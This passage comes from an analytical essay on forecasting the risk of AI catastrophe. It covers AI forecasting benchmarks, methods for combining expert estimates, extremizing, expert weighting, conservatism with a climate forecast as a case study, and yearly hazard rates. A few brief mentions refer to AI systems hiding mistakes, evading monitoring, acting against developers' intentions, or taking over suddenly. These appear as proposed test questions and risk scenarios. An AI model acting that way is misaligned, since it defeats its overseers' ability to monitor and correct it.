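Much of forecasters' performance on ForecastBench's market questions comes from the market's current price, which they see before they answer. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that repeating this price would have scored about 71 on market questions in August 2026, on an index where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6. Of the 527 entries with enough data, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been shown. The institute's own baseline models, which lack the specialised tools of the top entries, scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it.

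No comparable market price exists for a catastrophe in 2100. A price on extinction would be hard to trust anyway, because traders who bet on it correctly could not collect their winnings. AIRO's models can instead find other people's estimates on the web, including LEAP's and the tournament's. If the models rely on those estimates, as the ForecastBench entrants may rely on prices, AIRO partly repeats the opinions it is supposed to check. That could explain why its 12.3% for 2100 is so close to the 12% that the tournament's experts gave, but the agreement could also be a coincidence.

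The dashboard also uses different systems from the ones at parity. Cassi's forecaster combines several models with its own method for breaking up questions and searching for evidence, while AIRO uses general-purpose models separately. This difference matters less than the other problems, because Alexander estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind specialised ones.

Time horizon is a bigger obstacle. ForecastBench includes questions that look up to ten years ahead, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the resolved ones are mostly short-range. AIRO's models place about 96% of the risk before 2100 after 2030. AI systems' skill on conditional questions is also unproven. When AIRO asks its models how the risk would change if AI improved faster than expected, their 2030 estimate is 1.42 times as high. Alexander reports that when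 the institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones.

Even if the models were as good as superforecasters in every respect, that would do little to show that their long-range estimates are right, because the superforecasters' own short-range record did not show whose long-range estimates to believe. The two sets of estimates also conflict. In 2022, superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 2.1% chance, while AIRO's models, with a similar short-range record, give it about 12%. Some of the difference may reflect four years of rapid progress, which superforecasters would also take into account if they answered today. But similar track records are compatible with both estimates, so they don't make either one credible.

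Some of AIRO's forecasts can be checked soon. Its models' median forecast for the highest score on the index of AI ability on 10 March 2027 was 176. A single result will be weak evidence, but a series of them would show whether AI forecasters underestimate AI, as humans tend to. The dashboard also forecasts smaller harms, such as cyber incidents and AI systems acting against their developers' intentions. Those forecasts will provide more results to check, on subjects closer to the catastrophe than stock prices are.

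## Combining many estimates into one

In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group put the risk at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Track records don't show which group to believe. Decades of forecasting research support averaging such estimates, but that research mostly tested averaging on a different kind of disagreement.

### What averaging removes

Part of a forecaster's error is their own, and part is an error that everyone makes. Individual errors tend to cancel in an average, because some are too high and others too low. Shared errors remain. If the errors of *n* forecasters all have variance σ², and the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average's error is

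σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

Adding forecasters shrinks only the second term. Suppose forecasters typically misjudge a small risk by a factor of ten, and a researcher averages their estimates on a logarithmic scale. The table shows the typical error of the average.

| Forecasters | Independent errors | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 10 | factor of 10 | factor of 10 |
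| 10 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 5.1 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. In the formula above, that number can never exceed 1/ρ, so a thousand people whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 do no better than two people with independent errors. If the errors of LEAP's 339 experts had a correlation of only 0.2, the panel would be equivalent to fewer than five independent experts.

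Nobody can measure how correlated experts' errors are when they estimate the risk of AI catastrophe, but experts in other fields often give very similar answers. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites correlations between judges of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures overstate the correlation between errors, because they compare experts' judgments, which also agree when both experts are right.

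Forecasts of AI progress show a shared error more clearly. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts both gave AI less than a 10% chance of winning the olympiad gold medal that it later won. Any average of the two forecasts would also be below 10%, so averaging could not have produced a good forecast.

### The record of simple averages

*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of research, mostly on statistical forecasts of things like sales and economic growth. It traces the idea of combining forecasts to Francis Galton, who found in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was remarkably close to the truth. Combined forecasts usually beat individual ones. Bates and Granger worked out the theoretically best weights in 1969, which favor more accurate forecasters, but simple averages often do better, partly because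 researchers have to estimate those weights from past errors and can get them wrong. Researchers can't estimate weights this way for AI catastrophe, because there are no past errors to use.

Wang and colleagues also warn that combining forecasts is unlikely to help much if they all rely on the same information and similar methods. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022), a study of the Good Judgment Project, helps explain why. It separated forecasters' errors into bias, noise and missing information, and found that averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise, the random scatter in people's judgments. For untrained forecasters a month before a question resolved, reducing noise improved the Brier score by about 0.07, but averaging also added some bias and lost some information, which worsened it by about 0.02. Increasing the crowd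 from 5 people to 75 added little benefit.

Estimates of AI risk contain noise. In the study of conditional trees, the superforecasters' average nearly quadrupled because two people changed their minds. Averaging within each camp is a sensible way to reduce such fluctuations. But noise can't explain most of the gap between the camps, since their medians hardly moved during eight weeks of argument. Averaging across the camps is therefore a compromise between two views, and the choice of formula matters much more than it does within a camp.

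### Three kinds of average

The arithmetic mean adds the probabilities and divides by the number of forecasters. The median is the middle answer. The geometric mean of odds turns each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), then multiplies the *n* odds, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back into a probability.

For one forecast of 20% and one of 0.12%, the arithmetic mean is

(20% + 0.12%) / 2 ≈ 10%

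The odds are 0.25 and 0.0012, so the geometric mean of odds is

√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173, or a probability of 1.7%

The median of 0.12% and 20% is by convention halfway between them, which again gives about 10%. If everyone in each camp gave the same answer, a panel of 12 sceptics and 10 concerned members would have a median of 0.12%, and a panel of 10 sceptics and 12 concerned members would have a median of 20%. A few extreme answers have little effect on a median, but when a panel is almost evenly split, a small change in its membership can change the median a lot.

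The arithmetic mean is right for someone who thinks one of the two camps is correct but has no idea which. By the law of total probability, that person's estimate should be halfway between the two camps' estimates. *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes this argument about someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know whom to trust.

The arithmetic mean also keeps totals consistent. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 1% chance of any other catastrophe, while another reverses these numbers. If the two events can't both happen, the forecasters agree that the total risk is 21%. The arithmetic means are 10.5% each, which add up to 21%. The geometric means of odds give 4.8% each, for a total of 9.6%, less than half the risk both forecasters estimated.

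Defenders of the geometric mean reply that the arithmetic mean barely changes when a very low forecast falls even further. If the sceptics found strong new evidence and cut their estimate a hundredfold, from 0.12% to 0.0012%, the arithmetic mean would still be about 10%, while the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.7% to 0.17%. The geometric mean of odds also has the advantage of giving the same result whether people update before or after combining their forecasts, as long as they all agree on how strongly the new evidence should change the odds. However, new evidence should often also change how much we trust each forecaster, and an equally weighted geometric mean doesn't allow for that.

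A geometric mean is sensitive to very low forecasts, which is useful only if those forecasts are informative. The public's median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI fell by a factor of 600,000 when the survey's format and examples changed, and a geometric mean gives such differences a lot of influence. A single forecast of zero makes the combined estimate zero, regardless of the other forecasts.

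Tests on scored forecasts favour the geometric mean of odds. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a related method on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, and found that it beat several common alternatives. On 899 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds had the best Brier score of the three methods compared.

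| Average | All forecasts weighted equally | More weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |

Giving recent forecasts more weight helped more than changing the formula for combining them. About 36% of the events happened, so this comparison mainly tests ordinary probabilities, not probabilities as low as one in a thousand.

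Researchers could run a better test using resolved questions on any topic where half the forecasters said about 20% and the other half said about 0.1%. If none of 29 such events had happened, the average of about 10% would look too high, because with a 10% chance for each event, the chance of none happening would be only 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. The result might not carry over to AI risk, because on a question about next month's news, someone who says 0.1% may know something that the others don't.

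### Extremizing

Differences in knowledge are also the main argument for extremizing, which pushes a combined forecast further from 50%. Suppose ten people each give an event a 60% chance, and each has a different reason. Someone who knew all ten reasons could be much more confident than 60%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, adjust the combined probability *p* with the formula

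*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

This raises the odds to the power *a*. If *a* is 1, nothing changes, and if *a* is 2.5, a forecast of 60% becomes 73%.

According to Baron and colleagues, combined forecasts are too close to 50% partly because people who know they are missing information give less extreme answers. Random error also contributes, because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the best estimate is 99%, an error can raise a forecast by at most one percentage point but lower it by up to 99, which pulls the arithmetic mean towards 50%. The median avoids this second problem, so it should need less extremizing.

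The data from the project's first year fit this explanation. On 80 questions with two possible outcomes, the best value of *a* for the arithmetic mean was 2.43 among people who rated themselves as more expert and 3.08 among the rest. For the median, the best values were 1.78 and 2.34. Extremizing improved the experts' mean Brier score from 0.187 to 0.148. But Baron and colleagues chose these values after the questions had resolved. They also left out a question they considered misleading. Its average forecast was on the wrong side of 50%, and extremizing makes such forecasts worse.

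The best exponent also varies between crowds. On the Metaculus questions, an exponent of 1.5 improved the equally weighted geometric mean's score from 0.130 to 0.126, while 2.5 made it slightly worse.

Applying an exponent of 2.5 to the two camps' geometric mean of 1.7% lowers it to about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. That is one thirtieth of the sceptics' own estimate, even though half of the forecasters said 20%. The result could be right only if each camp had evidence against a catastrophe that the other had not taken into account.

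After eight weeks of exchanging arguments, the camps in the adversarial collaboration were mostly interpreting the same evidence differently, so they did not have much private evidence for extremizing to add up.

The 2022 study by Satopää and colleagues supports this reasoning. When forecasters had worked in the same team, their disagreements were mostly noise, and a simple average reduced that noise better than a method based on the assumption that they had different information. The study also suggests that people are unlikely to have different information about events further in the future, and its forecasts extended only 60 days ahead. Extremizing still improved those longer-range forecasts, but mainly by correcting a bias towards 50%. Nobody knows whether estimates of AI catastrophe risk have that bias.

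It may also be wrong to move forecasts away from 50%. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, argue that a forecast should move away from the base rate that everyone already knew. In their example, it rains in Phoenix, Arizona, on about 10% of days, so a forecast of 40% is more extreme than one of 30%, even though it is closer to 50%.

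Suppose two forecasters start at 10% and each raises their estimate to 30%, for independent reasons. Each reason multiplies the odds by 3.9, so together they justify a forecast of 62%. The formula above, with *a* = 2.5, would instead reduce 30% to 11%.

The same change could reverse the result for AI. If both camps had started from a base rate of 0.1%, their combined 1.7% would be a large increase, and extremizing away from 0.1% with the same exponent would raise it to 56%. The same formula can turn 1.7% into 0.004% or 56%, depending on the base rate. Lichtendahl and colleagues also show that when forecasters share much of their information, the best combined forecast can be less extreme than the average. Without a base rate that both camps accept, it is better not to extremize.

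### Weighting experts by test questions

The formulas so far treat everyone equally. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions. Each expert answers the questions of interest and a set of calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the researchers know or will soon learn (Colson and Cooke 2018, *Expert Elicitation*).

For each quantity, the expert gives three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The Classical Model then scores each expert on statistical accuracy, which measures how well the true values fit these percentages, and on informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, by Hanea and Nane, describes how the two scores combine into a weight for each expert.

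Weighting experts by their performance on test questions has a good record. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, examined 49 studies with 516 experts, on subjects from volcanoes to food prices after Brexit. They set the weights using about 80% of each study's test questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies.

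This is compatible with the success of simple averages because Cooke's experts differed enormously. Only 133 of the 516 passed a standard statistical test of accuracy, so there was a lot to gain from giving the others less weight. To check that the differences weren't luck, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. The real panel's average accuracy was in the top 5% of the shuffled results in 20 studies, compared with the two or three expected from luck alone.

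The weighted forecasts improved on the equally weighted ones by giving narrower ranges, but they were slightly less statistically accurate on the held-out questions. That tradeoff may suit a planner who needs a usable range, but it is less attractive for catastrophe risk, where false confidence can do great harm.

To use the model for AI risk, researchers would need suitable test questions. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* observes that many other projects have the advantage of concrete questions with answers in the near term. Some possible substitutes are:

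- **Government action.** The median LEAP expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI release on safety grounds by 2028, and a 75% chance by 2034. These answers are already close to the format that Cooke's model needs.
- **Damage.** The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about cybercrime losses in 2031. With rapid AI progress, experts saw a one-in-four chance that they would reach $93 billion or more.
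- **AI behaviour.** Researchers could ask how often a model that nobody has tested yet will hide its mistakes or evade monitoring in a specified experiment.
- **Human uplift.** Experts could predict the results of more laboratory trials like Active Site's before they are published.

The questions about AI behaviour are the most promising, because the camps disagree about how often AI systems will develop dangerous goals. But the tests would involve today's systems, and a sceptic and a pessimist could make the same predictions about those. Cooke's results show that experts who do well on some test questions tend to do well on others from the same field, but not that skill at predicting next year's models extends to predictions about the end of the century. In the 2022 tournament, short-range accuracy had no clear link to estimates of long-term risk.

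The weights can also be very unstable. In a study of melting ice sheets that used 20 experts, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights for every possible choice of 13 of the 16 test questions. Only eight experts ever received any weight, and seven of them received anything from none to all of the weight, depending on the questions. If something similar happened with the two camps, the combined estimate could jump between 0.12% and 20% when researchers replaced a few questions about cybercrime.

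### Who is on the panel

A combined estimate gives zero weight to anyone who isn't on the panel, so the choice of panelists can affect the result more than the choice of formula. The table shows this for panels with different shares of the two camps, assuming each panelist gives their camp's median.

| Concerned members | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
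| 50% | 10% | 1.7% | 10% |
| 90% | 18% | 12.8% | 20% |

For an evenly split panel, switching from the geometric mean to the arithmetic mean raises the combined estimate by a factor of six. Increasing the concerned share of the panel from 10% to 90% has a larger effect, multiplying the arithmetic mean by more than eight and the geometric mean by more than sixty.

In the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders at a summit on existential risk, the median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, but the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine of the 59 respondents said 70% or more. Using the mean instead of the median raises the headline figure by about a third. But no ordinary average of these answers could have been below 5%, the lowest answer.

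Broader panels have given much lower estimates for 2100, such as the 2022 tournament's 6% (experts) and 1% (superforecasters) for extinction from any cause, and LEAP's 5% for an AI catastrophe. Different definitions explain some of the gap, and the choice of participants probably explains much of the rest.

The survey's organisers acknowledge that the respondents had probably already concluded that these risks deserve dedicated attention. Someone who thinks advanced AI is a century away has little reason to become a leader in AI safety. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2033 AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Critics added that the invitations favoured people with similar beliefs, and that the reading list promoted some of the views that respondents then reported. An organiser replied that many attendees had formed their opinions long before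 and had probably answered before doing the reading. That would reduce the concern about the reading list, but not the concern about who was invited.

Selection can matter even among people with excellent forecasting records. In 2022, 11 members of the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a combined 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming no earlier catastrophe prevented advanced AI. The same question and formula gave 14% for the five who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined. Five people are too few to show much, but the difference is in the expected direction.

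A broader panel isn't necessarily better, since it may include many people who have spent only a few minutes on the subject. Researchers can at least choose panelists by a criterion that doesn't depend on the panelists' conclusions. Grace and colleagues invited people who had published at leading AI conferences, although the invitees still chose whether to reply.

Researchers can also publish each group's estimates separately, so readers can apply their own weights. A reader who gives the concerned camp a 30% chance of being right, and the sceptics 70%, should put the risk at about 6%. A reader who reverses those weights should put it at 14%.

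## Conservatism and long horizons

A forecaster who can't decide between the two camps may prefer to stay close to the past, in which AI has never caused a catastrophe. *Golden rule of forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015) sums up the whole field in one instruction, "be conservative". This seems to support staying close to the past, but it does not mean that forecasters should always expect little change.

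### The Golden Rule

Armstrong and colleagues call a forecast conservative if it is consistent with everything known about the situation and about forecasting methods. They started with a narrower idea, that forecasters should predict less change when uncertain, but gave it up because it led to contradictions. For example, if a shop with a small market share cuts the price of its baked beans by 20%, a forecast of unchanged sales ignores what is known about how prices affect sales.

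From this definition they derive 28 guidelines. The table shows some of them, with the average effect of following each one.

| Guideline | Papers that measured the effect | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Combine forecasts from different methods | 14 | 15% |
| Combine independent forecasts from several people | 10 | 15% |
| Weaken the trend if the data are variable or unstable | 8 | 12% |
| Use structured analogies | 3 | 57% |
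| Ask forecasters to write down reasons against their forecast | 1 | 8% |
| Modify the trend if the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back | 1 | 43% |
| Hide the purpose of the forecast from the forecaster | 0 | – |

Armstrong and colleagues found 105 papers that compared a conservative procedure with a less conservative one, and they count 102 as support for the conservative one. They count a paper as support even if the conservative procedure did only about as well as the other, and they wrote several of the papers themselves, but the margin is still large.

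They also report that ignoring a single guideline raises error by more than 40% on average. That average weights every guideline equally, although half of the 20 measured effects each come from a single paper. Weighting the guidelines by number of papers lowers the increase to about 34%, which is still substantial.

The guideline on long horizons would apply to any forecast for 2100 that extends a few years of AI benchmark results, but its 43% figure comes from a single study of new medicines. That study used 13 weeks of sales to forecast the first year, and borrowing growth trends from similar products worked better than a standard marketing model. It provides little evidence about forecasts that reach 74 years ahead.

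### Improbable events and probabilities

The journal that published the rule also published several commentaries on it. In *Is there a golden rule?*, Fildes and Petropoulos (2015) accept its main ideas for the average situation but give two cases in which they think it fails. In one, the recommended conservative adjustment made a causal model less accurate. In their reply, *Golden rule of forecasting rearticulated*, Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2015) argue that these examples favour the rule, since a method that weakens trends did best in one of the comparisons. They concede that the rule may not improve every forecast and that a forecaster can only expect it to help, as a doctor expects a treatment to help.

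Soyer and Hogarth's objection in *The golden rule of forecasting* (2015) matters more for catastrophes. They say the approach mainly extrapolates from the present, and they raise the problem of highly improbable events. Green and colleagues agree that missing such an event can be disastrous. To address this, they recommend the index method, in which the forecaster lists every factor known to matter, scores the situation on each one and adds up the scores. This method can include causes that a statistical model leaves out because they haven't varied in the past.

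The index method would not yield a probability of AI catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues turn index scores into forecasts by fitting a line through past cases, such as the scores and vote shares of earlier presidential candidates. Researchers could score today's AI industry on competition, security and oversight, but they have no earlier AI catastrophes from which to estimate the probability for a given score.

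The way researchers measure error can also hide improbable events. Many of the 105 papers used the median error, which ignores how large the worst misses are. If a dam has a 1% chance each year of bursting and doing $1 billion of damage, the expected damage is $10 million a year. Forecasting zero damage every year would give a median error of zero, because the forecast would be exactly right about 99 years in 100. An insurer would need the $10 million forecast, even though it would be wrong every year.

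Green and colleagues would probably agree about the dam, because they say forecasters should supply expected values and leave the choice of precautions to decision makers. They reject the precautionary principle, which they take to mean acting against any imaginable catastrophe regardless of its probability. They point out that extreme warming and extreme cooling are both possible, and that precautions against one would work against the other. But their argument assumes that someone can provide a reasonable probability, and the evidence for the rule is weakest on that point.

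Goodwin (2015), in *Is a more liberal approach to conservatism needed in forecasting?*, thinks the word "conservative" invites misunderstanding and asks for more research on how far the guidelines apply to probabilities and ranges. Green and colleagues call this suggestion sensible and list estimating uncertainty among the subjects that need research, but they see no need to wait before adopting the rule. That may be good advice for a company forecasting its sales, but estimates of AI catastrophe risk are probabilities, and the 102 papers provide much less support for applying the rule to them.

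### A no-change forecast for the climate

Two of the rule's inventors, Green and Armstrong, have made a public forecast with a horizon as long as those of AI forecasts. In *Forecasting global climate change* (2014), they predicted that the global average temperature would stay within 0.5°C of its 2013 level in every year to 2113. They asked for the forecast to be checked against the University of Alabama in Huntsville's satellite measurements of the lower atmosphere.

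Their main evidence was a test of forecasting rules on temperatures from 1851 to 1975, which extended earlier work in Green, Armstrong and Soon (2009), *Validity of Climate Change Forecasting for Public Policy Decision Making*. One rule predicted no change, and another added 0.03°C a year, which they took to be the central forecast of the UN's climate panel. For forecasts 11 to 100 years ahead, the warming rule's errors were about eight times as large as those of the no-change rule.

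The test was unfair to the warming forecast. It applied a rate projected for a future of high emissions to earlier decades, when emissions were much lower. It also ended in 1975, just before the recent warming began, which favored the rule that predicts no change.

The forecast already appears to have failed. Spencer (2025) reports in *2024 Sets New Record for Warmest Year In Satellite Era (Since 1979)* that 2024 was 0.77°C above the 1991–2020 average in the Alabama data. The long-run trend of 0.15°C per decade would put 2013 about 0.1°C above that average, making 2024 roughly 0.65°C warmer than 2013. 2024 would fall within the predicted range only if 2013 was at least 0.27°C above the average, well above the trend.

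Surface temperatures have stayed high since then. Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026) reports that October 2026 was the warmest October on record, at 1.75°C above pre-industrial levels. Baddour's *Global Temperatures Surpass 2 Degrees Above Pre-Industrial Levels for First Consecutive Week* (2026) reports that the world had its first full week above 2°C in November. A strong El Niño, a temporary warming of the Pacific, accounts for some of this heat, so the next few years may be cooler. But even at a steady 0.15°C per decade, the trend alone would pass the half-degree limit in the 2040s, almost 70 years before the forecast ends.

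A shorter test made the no-change rule look much better. In 2007 Armstrong offered Al Gore a ten-year bet that a no-change forecast would beat any forecast Gore supported, and put his chance of losing at one in three. Gore declined, but Armstrong tracked the bet anyway, using a warming rate of 0.03°C a year as the opposing forecast. Fox News' *Al Gore would have lost global warming bet academic says* reports that the no-change forecast won narrowly over 2008–2017, although the warming forecast was more accurate in the last two years. RealClimate's *Don't climate bet against the house* (2021), however, argues that the UN panel's forecasts were closer to 0.02°C a year. It adds that the satellite trend from 2007 to 2020 was above 0.03°C a year anyway, and that the no-change forecast had already fallen behind when scored on annual temperatures.

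Ten years was too short to tell the two forecasts apart reliably. A trend of 0.15°C per decade adds less than half as much in that time as the 0.34°C difference between 2023 and 2024 in the satellite data. Over a century it adds 1.5°C, three times what the no-change forecast allows. A rule that ignores a trend can therefore do well at short range, while noise hides the trend, but fail badly at long range as the trend accumulates.

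The Golden Rule didn't require this forecast. The rule is to use all relevant knowledge, and most climate scientists would include the effect of carbon dioxide. Green and Armstrong left that effect out because they considered the causes of climate change too poorly understood and too disputed. Whether a forecast counts as conservative can therefore depend entirely on what the forecaster accepts as knowledge.

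### Three conservative forecasts about AI

People who disagree about AI also disagree about what is known, and each of these forecasts could pass for the conservative one:

- AI's capabilities stay roughly as they are.
- AI's capabilities keep improving at their recent rate.
- AI causes no catastrophe, as it never has.

The first two contradict each other. The second and third could both come true, but the second weakens the evidence for the third, because the record without a catastrophe comes from AI systems far less capable than the ones the trend predicts. Someone who extends both the trend and the safe record is assuming that safety measures will keep up with capabilities, or that more capable systems won't be more dangerous, which may be true but doesn't follow from the record.

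The first forecast has done badly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes LEAP's Wave 8, a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Respondents forecast results on a METR benchmark that measures the longest software tasks AI can complete with at least 80% success, where length is the time a human expert needs. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours.

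A no-change forecast was therefore wrong by a factor of two within three weeks. The experts' forecast was much better, but they had expected a gain only slightly larger than this one to take just over eight months. A single model can produce a sudden jump, so this is weak evidence about the trend, but it fits the longer history of forecasters underestimating AI progress.

The experts also seem to have expected the trend to slow sharply. They forecast that the record would grow by a factor of 2.3, to 3.4 hours, by 2026. Growing by about the same factor again would take it to eight hours, but the median expert gave only a 50% chance of that happening by 2030. The superforecasters' date for a 50% chance was 2028, and the public's was 2037.

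It is hard to say whether the experts or the superforecasters were more conservative. The guideline on unstable data favours weakening the trend, as the experts did. But Armstrong and colleagues also discuss Moore's law, the observation that computer performance doubles about every two years. They say that forecasting slower growth would not be conservative without strong evidence that the causes of the growth had changed. People could use this argument to defend a steep trend in AI progress if they think its causes, such as growing investment and computing power, are equally durable, or to reject one if they expect the money or the data to run out.

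Forecasts of AI's overall impact have also risen. The institute asked panelists to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters started lower and moved about twice as far, which suggests that their earlier answers were too close to the status quo, at least given what they have learned since.

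The survey also asked about artificial general intelligence, defined roughly as affordable AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree by 2100 that it exists. If that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives unconditional chances of about 20%, 40% and 60% by those dates. So even a fairly cautious panel expects the first forecast to be wrong.

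### Evidence from long-range forecasts

The third forecast, that no catastrophe will happen, favours the status quo. A participant in the Good Judgment Project explains in *Raising the forecasting waterline (part 1)* that people could beat most other forecasters there by doing the same. Many of the questions were about possibilities prominent in the news, which were easy to imagine and therefore easy to overestimate. The same could well be true of AI catastrophe, which has been in the news a lot.

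But predicting no change becomes less reliable as the horizon gets longer. A government with a 2% chance of falling each month has only a 30% chance of surviving five years (0.98⁶⁰). The project's questions mostly closed within a year, so forecasters scored better if they recognized how rarely things change quickly. The questions didn't test whether the same forecasters could tell what would change eventually.

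Very few studies have tested how accurate long-range forecasts are. Muehlhauser (2019) looked at past forecasts that reached at least ten years ahead in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and found it difficult to learn much from them. Many were too vague to score, and few came with probabilities. There was usually no simple baseline to compare them with, so a good record might only have meant that the questions were easy.

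*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) is a rare study of how accurate long-range forecasts are. It used forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 of the chances of nuclear proliferation and border changes over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Both kinds of event are rare and develop slowly, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear proliferation but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time for borders, where specialists had no advantage at short range.

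These results are somewhat encouraging for long-range forecasts of rare events, since specialists sometimes had useful knowledge about the next 25 years. One possible reason is that a nuclear programme takes years and leaves signs a specialist can follow, whereas a border can change after a sudden political collapse. A gradual loss of control over AI might also leave signs, but a sudden takeover might not.

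The study also shows how much a long-range forecasting record can depend on a single event. Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores for alternative histories and found that the specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, but would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. AI capabilities have recently changed much faster than borders or the number of nuclear powers, so the study's subjects are an easier test of forecasting than AI is.

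### What the estimates imply about each year

Without a long-range record to rely on, one can at least check what a long-range estimate assumes. A useful way to do this is to convert it into a hazard rate, the chance per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. If a forecaster gives probabilities *P*₁ by year *T*₁ and *P*₂ by year *T*₂, the average rate between them is

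*h* = 1 − ((1 − *P*₂) / (1 − *P*₁))^(1/(*T*₂ − *T*₁))

LEAP's median expert gave an AI catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050, so the rate for the years in between is

1 − (0.98 / 0.997)^(1/20) ≈ 0.09%

The table applies the formula to LEAP's other median, 5% by 2100, and to the AI models' forecasts on the AIRO dashboard, which were 0.47%, 6% and 12.3% for the same three deadlines. The calculations treat each deadline as the end of the year.

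| Period | LEAP experts, chance per year | AIRO models, chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the forecast to 2030 | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 2031–2050 | 0.09% | 0.29% |
| 2051–2100 | 0.06% | 0.14% |

Hazard rates make estimates with different deadlines comparable. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade implies a rate of over 1% a year. That is at least 12 times any of LEAP's rates, even though his estimate is specifically for extinction.

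LEAP's rates are nearly flat. The small rise and fall could easily come from rounding, because a median of 1.6% for 2050 instead of 2% would have made the rate about 0.07% throughout. A flat rate is surprising for AI, because the same panel expects AI to become far more capable. It would be natural for a danger whose causes stay the same, such as asteroid impacts.

A rough calculation shows how surprising this is. Suppose that only artificial general intelligence could cause the catastrophe, and that the chance that it exists rises steadily from zero at the end of 2030, through the Wave 8 figures, to 80% in 2100. That chance then averages about 21% in 2031–2050 and 64% in 2051–2100. To match LEAP's rates, the yearly risk in a world that has such AI would have to be about 0.4% in the first period and 0.1% in the second. The experts' answers would imply that general AI becomes about four times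 safer after 2050. Less capable AI could also cause a catastrophe, which would make the drop smaller, and the medians come from two different surveys. Still, the experts seem to expect either considerable progress in safety or that most of the danger will come soon after general AI arrives.

AIRO's estimates have a clearer peak. Its models' average estimate is only 0.01% for the first 12 months but 0.29% a year for 2031–2050, almost 30 times as high. The rate then falls by half. If it had stayed at 0.29% after 2050, the estimate for 2100 would be 18.5% instead of 12.3%. This pattern is consistent with AI becoming dangerous over the next few decades and people then learning to control it or losing the ability to build it. LEAP's forecasts for a world with rapid AI progress also imply a fall after 2050, from 0.21% to 0.11% a year.

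The rate can fall without anything becoming safer, though. Suppose there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is very hard to control, in which case the risk of catastrophe is 3% a year, and a 90% chance that it poses no risk at all. The overall rate starts at 0.3%. After 50 years without a catastrophe, the chance that AI is the dangerous kind has fallen to about 2.4%, because dangerous AI would probably have caused a catastrophe by then. The overall rate is now 0.07%, even though the risk in each case has stayed the same.

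These two explanations have different implications for policy. If the rate falls because researchers solve the problem, speeding up their work should reduce the total risk. If it falls only because survival is evidence that the world was safe all along, faster research may not reduce the risk. The published medians are consistent with both explanations. To tell them apart, researchers could ask forecasters, for example, what the yearly risk would be in 2070 if general AI had existed since 2040, and whether their answer depends on how AI is built and regulated in the meantime.

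### Moving towards a disputed prior

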